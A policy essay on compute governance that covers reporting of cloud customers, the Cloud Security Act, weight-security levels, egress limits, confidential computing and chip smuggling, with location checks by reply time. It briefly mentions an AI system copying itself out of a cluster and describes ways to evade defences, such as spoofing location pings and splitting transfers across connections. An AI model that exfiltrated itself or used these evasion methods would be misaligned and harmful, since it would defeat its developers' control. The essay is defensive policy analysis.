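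Near-threshold reports do name the customer. If providers had to report anyone above half the threshold, the company in the example would appear in four reports. To get its 1,200 chips without being reported, it would need at least eight providers instead of four, and would have to manage more contracts and use smaller clusters that are harder to combine. The drawback is that many honest medium-sized customers would also appear in the reports.

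Providers could also look for shared customers with private set intersection, the list-matching technique that Egan and Heim mention. In one common version it works as follows:

1. Provider A scrambles its customers' identification numbers with a secret key, and provider B does the same with a different key.
2. They exchange the scrambled lists.
3. Each scrambles the other's list a second time with its own key.
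4. They compare the results. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists has the same final code on both.

The basic method shows only that two providers have a customer in common, so they still need a rule for adding up that customer's chips. A provider could also cheat by adding a rival's suspected customers to its own list to see which ones match, and an auditor would have to check for this. The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 for ten providers to 4,950 for a hundred.

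Seferis and Fist prefer that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. They think this would probably work, partly because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training. That assumption is reasonable for very large runs, but far more companies can supply 334 B200s.

They also set a modest goal, which is to make a hidden training run take at least three years, so that the resulting model would be out of date. This is reasonable if the worry is a rival at the frontier. It is less reassuring if the worry is a model that can help with cyberattacks, since that model may still be dangerous when it is three years behind.

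### After an alarm

The Singapore company said it would run a chatbot for local shops. Suppose its chips have now spent two weeks doing what looks like training. The provider needs a procedure that gives the company a chance to explain itself but does not let it finish the work in the meantime. It could have five steps:

1. Keep the records. The provider saves the billing, network and power data for the period before its systems delete them, and notes what raised the alarm.
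2. Question the customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank asking about an unusual payment. The company may simply be adapting a published model to answer questions about the shops, which is also training.
3. Report. If the answer does not fit the records, or none arrives by a deadline, the provider sends the file to the authorities.
4. Suspend. The provider restricts the customer's access while somebody investigates.
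5. Hear an appeal. Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it by a fixed date, and the provider keeps the customer's files safe until then.

Heim and colleagues mention options short of closing a customer's account, such as slowing the customer's access, reducing its chips or turning off only the job in question. Pausing a training run is fairly mild, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume later. Turning off a model that serves the public cuts off all its users immediately, so it should usually require stronger evidence, though an attack in progress would be an exception.

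Even a mild suspension is expensive. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, 1,000 idle chips cost $96,000 a day. A provider that had to cover all of a customer's losses from a mistaken suspension would hesitate to suspend anyone, while one that owed nothing might suspend customers too readily. A standard could make the provider refund the rent and protect it from larger claims if it had followed the procedure.

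Banking is an awkward model for customer appeals. When an American bank reports a customer as suspicious, it may not tell the customer, because that would warn criminals. A compute customer cannot challenge a report it does not know about, but it will notice a suspension. The provider could keep the report secret and still give a general reason for the suspension, so that the customer can respond.

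### The Cloud Security Act

In the United States, a provider may break the law by reporting a suspicious customer. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud companies from voluntarily giving customers' content or records to the government, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a barred company may be unable to tell the Commerce Department unless officials first obtain a legal order, which they are unlikely to seek for a customer they don't know about.

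The Cloud Security Act would add an exception letting cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer is a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican cosponsor, chairs the House committee on competition with China.

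The sponsors have described the bill inconsistently. Moolenaar said it would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), written before the bill had a number, also reported that the bill's text contained know-your-customer rules. But the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications" about specified foreign entities, and lists changes to the disclosure law. The sponsors may have dropped the identity checks before filing, or Moolenaar may have been describing what they hoped for.

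The bill, H.R. 9546, was introduced in the House on June 30, 2026, and went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

Even if the bill passed, a voluntary system would depend on providers reporting their own paying customers, and some would prefer not to look into what those customers do. The Commerce Department might also learn of rentals it could do little about, since § 744.24 does not cover chips that have never left the United States. But the bill would remove a real obstacle for providers that do want to report. There seems to be no good reason to keep that obstacle for usage records, though the case for letting providers volunteer customers' content is weaker.

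Providers could do something similar by contract, because the existing law allows disclosure with the customer's consent. A standard could require large customers to agree in advance that the provider may report specified usage records. The same law restricts sharing between companies less. A provider can generally give another provider a customer's billing records, though not its content, so competition law is a bigger obstacle to the exchanges described above than this law is.

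### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

The strongest privacy objections concern rules that providers could follow only by looking at customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Besides identity checks, the rule would have required American providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. But the draft rule did not explain how a provider would know what a model could do, and a provider cannot tell that from chip-hours.

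Lu argues that the US government can probably require reports of objective figures, such as the compute used or the length of a training run, because American courts often give less protection to information that people have already handed to a company. Customers who encrypt their content have a better claim to privacy. A provider that searched that content only because the government wanted the search might count as a government agent, bound by the constitutional limits on searches. Lu also thinks that forcing providers to write decryption tools would probably violate the providers' freedom of speech.

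These arguments concern the US Constitution, which may give little protection to a foreign company with no presence in the United States. They still matter for a standard aimed at foreign customers, because a provider has to monitor its American customers too to find the foreign ones.

Usage records are less sensitive than content, but some reveal more than they appear to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design or weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. A recording with 10 million samples a second could therefore help someone steal this information. Sampling once a second reveals much less and still works well in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, so a standard should call for the lowest sampling rate that is adequate, and require providers to delete detailed recordings once they have a result.

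Even the number of chips a customer rents can be a trade secret. A sudden jump in a developer's rentals may reveal that it has begun training its next model, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. So the staff who monitor customers should be separate from those who build and sell models.

Competition authorities would also worry about rivals exchanging customer lists, which companies could use to divide up the market. Sending reports to a public body avoids most of this risk but gives that body a detailed picture of the industry. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition because their proposal covered only customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At $4 per chip-hour, 334 B200s cost about $12 million a year, so a standard based on the November threshold would affect smaller firms than they had in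 mind.

### When the provider cannot see inside

A customer can use confidential computing to hide its code and data from the provider. The provider could still do most of the monitoring described here, because it would know how many chips it had rented out, for how long, how much power they drew and how much data entered and left. The provider could lose some of the readings from the chips themselves if the software that collects them runs on the customer's side.

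The provider would also no longer be able to settle a doubtful case by inspecting the customer's workload, even with a court order. If the Singapore company said it was only adapting a model for its chatbot, the provider would have to accept that claim or act on circumstantial evidence.

The same technology might eventually help. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that privacy and verification may be compatible, because the hardware that hides a customer's work can also produce proof of which program is running. The Singapore company could then prove it was running an approved program for adapting models, without revealing its data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate from Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years. Until providers can rely on such proofs, a standard should not require them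 to certify what a customer's model can do.

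## Protecting model weights from theft

Running a stolen model is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, put the cost for a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also be free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions, but would first have to move a very large file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are easier to defend than ideas because nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

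### Where the weights are during a rental

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 B200 chips to run a model with a trillion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. The model takes up about 1 terabyte, which is too much for one chip's memory but fits on a server with eight chips. The cluster may therefore contain 125 complete copies of the model while it serves the public.

Training also creates copies of the model weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI data centres where hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour. Developers save the model often during training so that a failure does not ruin the run. A version saved late in training is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

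| Stage | Where the weights are | Who may be able to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | Files and backups in the provider's storage | The customer's authorised staff, the provider's storage administrators, and anyone who has the encryption key |
| **Loading** | The network between storage and the chips | Network administrators, or someone tapping a cable |
| **Training** | Chip memory, with saved versions in storage | The customer's researchers and the servers' administrators |
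| **Serving** | Chip memory in every server that runs the model | The same people, and attackers who break in through the public service |
| **After the rental** | Old backups, discarded drives and memory that nobody cleared | Technicians and the next customer |

The provider's administrators also have a way into each server that the customer cannot easily monitor. Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer used to restart and repair the machine remotely. It works even when the main operating system is off, and it can change the software that starts the server. An attacker who takes over the controller can plant malicious code that survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

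The provider and customer divide the work of protecting all this roughly as in the "securer" role that Heim and colleagues describe, but the exact division depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare servers must keep the operating system up to date, while one that rents a managed cluster leaves this to the provider.

Responsibility is least clear for shared software. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let a program escape from its container, the software compartment meant to confine it. The Atlantic Council notes that a flaw in such widely used software affects customers whichever cloud they choose. It also found that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help. A customer who isn't told about a flaw has no reason to check whether someone copied its weights before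 the fix. A standard should require providers to tell affected customers about serious flaws even when the customer has nothing to install.

### RAND's classes of attack

Most discussion of weight security uses RAND's terms. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 types of attack, grouped into nine classes.

| Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|
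| **Running unauthorised code** | Using a software flaw that the maker has not fixed |
| **Compromising credentials** | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| **Undermining access control** | Using a hidden weakness in the login system |
| **Bypassing the main defences** | Finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine |
| **AI-specific attacks** | Getting a model to run harmful code through a prompt |
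| **Unusual access to data or networks** | Tapping a cable, or reading a chip's electrical emissions |
| **Physical access** | Entering the data centre |
| **Supply chain attacks** | Tampering with software or equipment before it arrives |
| **Human intelligence** | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

The experts rated how feasible each type of attack was for five groups of attackers. They mostly agreed about hacking and about the less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and what the most capable governments can do. RAND suspects its ratings for those governments are too low, because most of their operations never become public.

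Good protection against one class of attack does not make up for poor protection against another. A company can encrypt every file and still lose its model to an employee who has permission to decrypt it.

### The five security levels

RAND defined each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical additions | Independent layers of defence |
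|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at random | Multifactor login, basic access rules | Not specified |
| **SL2** | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Managed encryption keys, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow access to weights, expert teams that attack the system to test it | 2 |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
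| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a state gives the target. RAND had in mind states that can run more than 100 SL4 operations each year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets, so they can spend heavily on methods made for a single victim.

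Regulators should be careful about turning these levels into law. RAND said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about the upper two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Although an auditor can check that a data centre has four layers of defence, nobody has shown that four layers are enough.

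RAND also wrote the levels for AI developers, so they do not fit cloud providers exactly. If a provider did everything that SL3 requires of a data centre but rented it to a developer whose staff share passwords, the weights would not have SL3 protection. A provider's certificate should therefore cover only the provider's own part and list what the customer still has to do.

### Attempts to specify the highest level

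In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that one kind of SL5 site can be built with proven technology. The advance is limited, because such a site would only run finished models, have few outside connections and use fixed software. The design relies on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services, and asks for detailed designs and prototypes, so the finding is not yet based on a working site.

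Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, similarly thought that adding more controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside", and preferred to build a special-purpose one that works more like a factory. This is discouraging for an ordinary cloud company, whose business depends on letting customers run what they like.

The most detailed attempt to cover training as well is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies. The draft plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network that has no connection to the internet. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate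 it within six months of deciding to.

A customer could not rent such a site by logging in from an ordinary office, because the draft requires remote offices to have the same physical protection as the data centre. SL5 therefore suits a few dedicated sites rather than a market in rented compute. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach SL5, which is probably a more realistic way to pay for it than charging ordinary cloud customers.

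Work on the lower levels matters more for most providers but is less advanced. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centres from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. But Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres still lacked established security standards of their own.

### Where leading companies stand

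AI companies rarely publish enough about their security for outsiders to assign them a level. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. This was one informed person's guess and is now 19 months old. A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reached the compatible conclusion that neither data centres nor laboratories could stop a capable state from stealing weights.

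Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually open about the gap between what the company plans to do and what it thinks the industry needs. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing measures for ASL-3, a category from its own safety policy. It also promises research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and reported in April 2026 that those projects had begun.

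Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone to meet the higher standard could fall behind less careful competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause if its protections were not ready in time, but has since made some measures depend on what others do. The argument is self-serving, though it may still be right. It is also a fair reason to adopt a common standard, since companies could no longer use this excuse if their competitors had to meet the standard too.

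Renting chips makes it harder to judge how well a company protects its model weights. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which operate machines that Anthropic uses. Even if none of the three is planning a theft, a developer cannot truthfully claim protection from its cloud provider's staff unless it knows what those staff can access.

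### Giving fewer people and programs access

A developer can reduce the number of possible thieves by letting fewer people read the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some wanted to limit it to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

A narrow interface makes the disagreement less important. A researcher sends an experiment to a program that runs it and returns the result, so the researcher never opens the weights file. This stops most casual copying, and a thief who steals the researcher's password gets only the same limited access. Research is slower, however, because someone has to build the interface and approve requests that it doesn't support. The interface also doesn't protect the weights if an old copy of them remains somewhere else, or if the thief is the administrator who runs it.

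The same approach works for software. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed programs inside a weight enclave. This keeps out programs an attacker has slipped in, but testing would be a heavy burden because developers constantly change their code and rely on outside libraries. A harmful change that passes the tests would also be validly signed.

Some people will need full access to the weights under any rules. For these people, a standard can require that two people approve each export and that access records be stored where neither can alter them. This would prevent one dishonest employee from taking the model alone, but it would not stop two people working together, or one whose colleague approves requests without reading them. The cloud provider's technicians should need the customer's approval to open a machine that holds the customer's weights, except in an emergency,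 and the customer should see a record either way.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because they act on their own with permissions a person gave them. An agent with a researcher's account can access whatever the researcher can. Thiergart and colleagues expect that many defences against state hackers would also hinder an AI system that tried to copy itself out, but they leave specific measures to a later draft.

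### Encryption, and who holds the key

Encryption makes a stolen drive or an intercepted file useless to a thief without the key, so the important choice is who holds the key. Encryption takes few resources, and RAND expects encrypted storage from SL1 upwards.

If the cloud provider holds the encryption key, the developer has little to manage, but a dishonest administrator may be able to decrypt the weights, and so may a government that orders the provider to hand them over. If the developer holds the key in its own hardware, the stored files are safe from both, and anyone who steals them from the provider can't read the weights. The developer must then look after the key. RAND's SL5 measures forbid any way to recover a lost key, so a serious mistake could destroy access to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

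Chips have to decrypt a model's weights to use them, no matter who holds the key. Ordinary encryption therefore protects the weights in storage and on the network, but leaves them readable in memory while the model is running, which is all the time for a popular model.

### Limiting outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders one more option. They can let so little data leave the cluster that copying a whole model takes too long to be practical. For the 1-terabyte model, the calculation is:

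- 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits
- 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second
- 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits a second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days, at 10 megabits per second

A nine-day delay helps only if someone notices the theft within that time. A lower limit gives more time to notice it but leaves less capacity for legitimate answers. The table assumes 4 bytes per token of text and 50 tokens per second for each user.

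| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
| **1 gigabit per second** | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| **100 megabits per second** | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| **10 megabits per second** | 9 days | 6,250 |
| **0.25 megabits per second** | 1 year | About 150 |

These figures leave out the extra data that web connections add, so the real numbers of users would be lower. Still, 10 megabits per second might be enough for an internal research cluster or a small text service, but it would be far too little for a popular chatbot or a model that generates video.

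This may explain the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts about such limits. Some thought the limits were very useful and had almost no downside, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work, and both views can be right for different clusters.

A thief can also make the file smaller. Rounding the weights to 4 bits halves the transfer time to about four and a half days, usually with some loss of quality. The limit has to apply to the cluster's total traffic, because a thief who could use ten connections at 10 megabits per second each would copy the unrounded file in 22 hours. Small models get little protection, since one with 7 billion 8-bit weights could be copied in about an hour and a half at 10 megabits per second.

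The limit on outgoing data should be in hardware, because an attacker who controls the cluster's software could turn off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues make this the last line of defence, meant to hold even if nobody detects the theft. They admit that it works only if the weights are much larger than the data that needs to leave. To reduce that data, they suggest processing results inside the enclave first, for example by sending out only a model's final answer and not its intermediate reasoning.

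Customers sometimes have good reasons to move their own weights, such as when a rental ends. The draft would send large transfers on encrypted drives, which is slow but manageable for a single move. Training one model across several sites is much harder because the sites must constantly exchange large updates, and Thiergart and colleagues think this may not be feasible under their rules. A thief could also use a drive, so a network limit provides little protection if people can carry drives out of the building.

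### Keeping customers apart

Cloud companies often put several customers on the same hardware. Virtual machines and containers are supposed to stop one customer from reading another's data, but flaws like the one in Nvidia's toolkit sometimes let a program escape them. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that a chip may still hold a previous customer's data if nobody clears its memory properly. An attacker needs only an account with the same provider to exploit such mistakes.

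The simple remedy is to give each customer whole servers. This is expensive for a customer that needs a tenth of a chip, and the provider has to leave the rest idle. But a developer with a 1-terabyte model fills whole servers anyway, so a standard could forbid sharing any machine that holds valuable weights without raising costs much.

A customer with a separate server is still at risk from whoever used it before. A previous customer with full control of a bare server might have been able to alter its built-in software, and the change would remain for the next customer. The provider should therefore check this software and clear all memory between rentals. The servers also share a management network, and an attacker who got into it could reach many customers' machines.

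### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Even on a server of its own, a developer's model is readable in memory while it runs.

Confidential computing addresses this gap by keeping the weights in a protected area of memory that the operating system and the provider's administrators cannot read. Remote attestation lets the developer check, from a distance, that this protection is on before it sends the key. A typical sequence is:

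1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. The developer's key server sends a random number to the rented machine, so that the machine cannot reply with an old answer.
3. The main processor and the AI chip each compute a short fingerprint of the software they have loaded, and sign it together with the random number.
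4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The machine decrypts the weights there and encrypts whatever leaves.

If an administrator has swapped in altered software, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of the technology for running models: protecting the user's data, which would matter most to a hospital using a rented model, and protecting the model, which would matter most to its developer.

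RAND's experts disagreed on many points but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In 2024, RAND still judged it not ready for production and listed it under SL4 with the qualifier "when available".

Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that the software is safe. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass attestation. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might extract data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone, and that current products cannot prevent this.

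On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor's defences can also undermine the AI chip's. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, avoids this weakness by not relying on the main processor to be trustworthy. But new hardware features take years to develop, so a standard written now has to work with chips that have the weakness.

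In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, working with a security company, demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the stolen keys, they could also make an AI workload appear to be protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not.

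Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this type, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. The reply is a reasonable description of the products, but it is a problem for cloud customers because the provider always has physical access. Confidential computing still helps a great deal, because a thief who works for the provider can no longer copy the weights from a desk and has to open a server and attach equipment unnoticed. The developer still depends on the provider's guards and on the chip manufacturer.

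The measured slowdown is small, at least for running language models. In 2024 Phala Network, a company that sells confidential cloud services, tested Nvidia's H100 and found a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests. Large models showed almost none, because most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data into and out of the chip, and a large model spends a greater share of its time calculating. Phala has a commercial interest in reporting a low figure, but this explanation makes sense.

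The tests did not cover training across many chips, which is harder because the chips constantly exchange data that must also be encrypted. Before a standard requires confidential computing for training, an independent party should measure the slowdown on a large cluster. Each 1% of slowdown would add $500,000 to the cost of a $50 million training run.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In a distillation attack, the competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson cite cases that Anthropic has reported.

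None of the defences above would prevent this, because the attacker is a customer receiving the answers it paid for. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would carry in less than an hour.

The developer has a better chance of stopping distillation than the cloud provider because it can limit how much each account may ask and look for groups of accounts that send similar questions. A company that only rents out the chips normally cannot see the questions. A standard for compute providers should leave the prevention of distillation to developers, and should not let providers present a certificate for weight security as evidence that a model is safe from copying.

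### Which level to ask of which provider

Setting the security level by the provider's size would put the effort in the wrong place. A large cloud company may have a cluster that runs only openly published models, whose weights anyone can download, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of such models. A small company may hold the only copy of a dangerous model, which would make it the more attractive target for thieves.

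A better rule would depend on what each cluster holds:

| What the cluster holds | Level for the provider's part |
|---|---|
| **Openly published models** | SL1 or SL2, mainly to protect customers' data |
| **Private models without unusual dangers** | SL2 |
| **Leading companies' newest models** | SL3 now, with a date for reaching SL4 |
| **Models that a government considers critical to national security** | SL4, or SL5 at a dedicated site |

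The provider usually cannot tell what a customer's files contain, so the customer would have to declare the security level it needs, and the provider would have to refuse work that needs a higher level than it offers. Some developers would declare too low a level to save money. The standard could reduce this by requiring developers to declare the level set by their safety policy or regulator, instead of letting their purchasing departments choose.

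For now, a general requirement should stop at about SL3. Experts mostly agree on what SL3 should contain, and it is the lowest level meant to stop insiders, who are a large part of the risk in a rented cluster. Requiring SL4 immediately would probably produce certificates nobody could rely on, since specialists still disagree about what it takes to meet that level. But without a date for requiring SL4, providers would have no reason to order the hardware and redesign their sites, which takes years.

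Even SL3 would be hard on small providers, because many of the costs are fixed. A company needs skilled security staff and outside experts to test its defences whether it has 1,000 chips or 100,000. If this cost $10 million a year and chips rented for $4 an hour around the clock, a provider with 1,000 chips would spend 29% of its annual revenue of about $35 million on security, while one with 100,000 chips would spend 0.3% of about $3.5 billion.

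Small companies would then lose their most valuable customers to the large clouds, which already hold most of the compute. RAND recommends that AI security rules be proportionate, and certifying single clusters instead of whole companies would be one way to achieve this. A small provider could secure one data hall to SL3 and keep the rest at SL2, or rent space in a building whose owner has already paid for much of the protection. IAPS suggests phasing in a standard, starting with current best practice, which would also give small firms time to comply.

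The security of weights also depends on the country where the cluster is. RAND, whose analysis mostly assumed an attack from abroad, warned that weights are much harder to protect where the intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. The host government can send officials into the data center. A developer considering renting there would need to know who could order the provider to open a server, which no security level covers. Anthropic suggests that companies and states under the same enforced safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Governments that spy on one another will find that hard to accept, and a developer might sensibly keep its newest model at home and run older ones abroad.

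## Securing the building, the chips and the staff

Identity checks, usage records and encryption are of limited use if the chips are not where the provider says they are, or if somebody has opened the machines. Inspectors can check part of this by walking through the building and counting the chips. Timing a chip's replies to messages can also help check its location remotely, because a distant chip cannot reply as quickly as a nearby one.

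### From delivery to disposal

Suppose a provider in Malaysia buys 1,000 B200 chips, which arrive in 125 servers of eight chips each. The receiving staff should check the servers' serial numbers against the manufacturer's shipping list before anyone signs for the delivery, because afterwards it is hard to tell whether a missing server disappeared on the road or from the loading bay. A label is poor evidence, since a thief can move it to another machine. Once the servers are running, each B200 can sign a message with a key its manufacturer built into it, and that signature is much harder to fake than a label.

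The provider then records the rack position of every server and repeats the count on a schedule. An outside inspector will probably check only a sample. If 50 of the 125 servers are missing, an inspector who picks 10 at random from the list has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one missing server. If only five are missing, picking 20 gives a 59% chance. Sampling is therefore better at catching a company that has shipped its chips to China than a technician who sells a few. Software that counts every chip daily can help catch the technician, provided that someone else runs it.

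Repairs make it easy to hide a loss. If 5% of 1,000 chips fail each year, about 50 leave the building for legitimate reasons, and a dishonest manager could send out some working chips with them. The manufacturer should confirm the serial number of each chip it gets back, and the provider should count the chip as missing until then.

Old chips are still worth stealing, and US rules still control the H100, which went on sale in 2022. A provider that sells used chips should check the buyer as carefully as it would a large customer, especially since a second-hand buyer takes on the duties of § 744.24. If the provider destroys the chips instead, a witness should record their serial numbers, and the provider should destroy the servers' drives separately because they may hold model weights. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry.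 A registry would let a regulator follow a chip from one owner to the next, which is impossible with any single provider's records.

### Where chips have gone missing

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. A count on delivery or an inspection while the chips were in place would have found nothing wrong. Detecting the smuggling required a later, unannounced inspection.

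Chips can also disappear before they reach a data centre. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. He explains that chip designers often sell through a series of companies, such as server makers, distributors and resellers, and that smugglers can divert chips at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

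In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

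Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US officials secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky. A hidden tracker works while the chips are switched off in a crate, but becomes useless once somebody unpacks the servers and throws the packaging away.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise points out that such estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling remains undetected.

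### Finding a chip from its reply time

Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light, which limits any signal to about 300 km per millisecond. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

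The signal has to travel both ways, so the formula is:

greatest distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 300 km of the server. Light travels more slowly through fibre-optic cables, at about 200 km per millisecond, so the true distance is usually shorter.

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Greatest distance through ordinary fibre |
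|---|---|---|
| **1 millisecond** | 150 km | 100 km |
| **2 milliseconds** | 300 km | 200 km |
| **5 milliseconds** | 750 km | 500 km |
| **13 milliseconds** | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |

A regulator should use the larger distances, because radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the full speed of light.

Network delay makes the location estimate less precise. A chip 50 km away could in theory reply in a third of a millisecond. If winding cables, busy routers and the signing itself add 2 milliseconds, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 350 km. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to that radius. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Even that requires keeping unexplained delay to about 0.2 milliseconds.

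Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A bad connection will therefore produce false alarms, but it won't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. To reduce false alarms, the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

How much precision a regulator needs depends on how close the chip is meant to be to China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply to a server in Singapore within a generous 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, which even a data centre that really is in Hanoi might miss. Using several servers in different directions can narrow the area. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites CSET's figure of 39 to 500 servers for a worldwide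 network.

The obvious way to cheat is to extract the key from a chip, send the chip to China and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in its place. This would be difficult, but researchers have already extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment. A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. The server will record that the chip isn't responding, but the chip may have been stolen, may have lost power or may still be in its box. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists the inability to check chips during shipping and storage as the method's main weakness.

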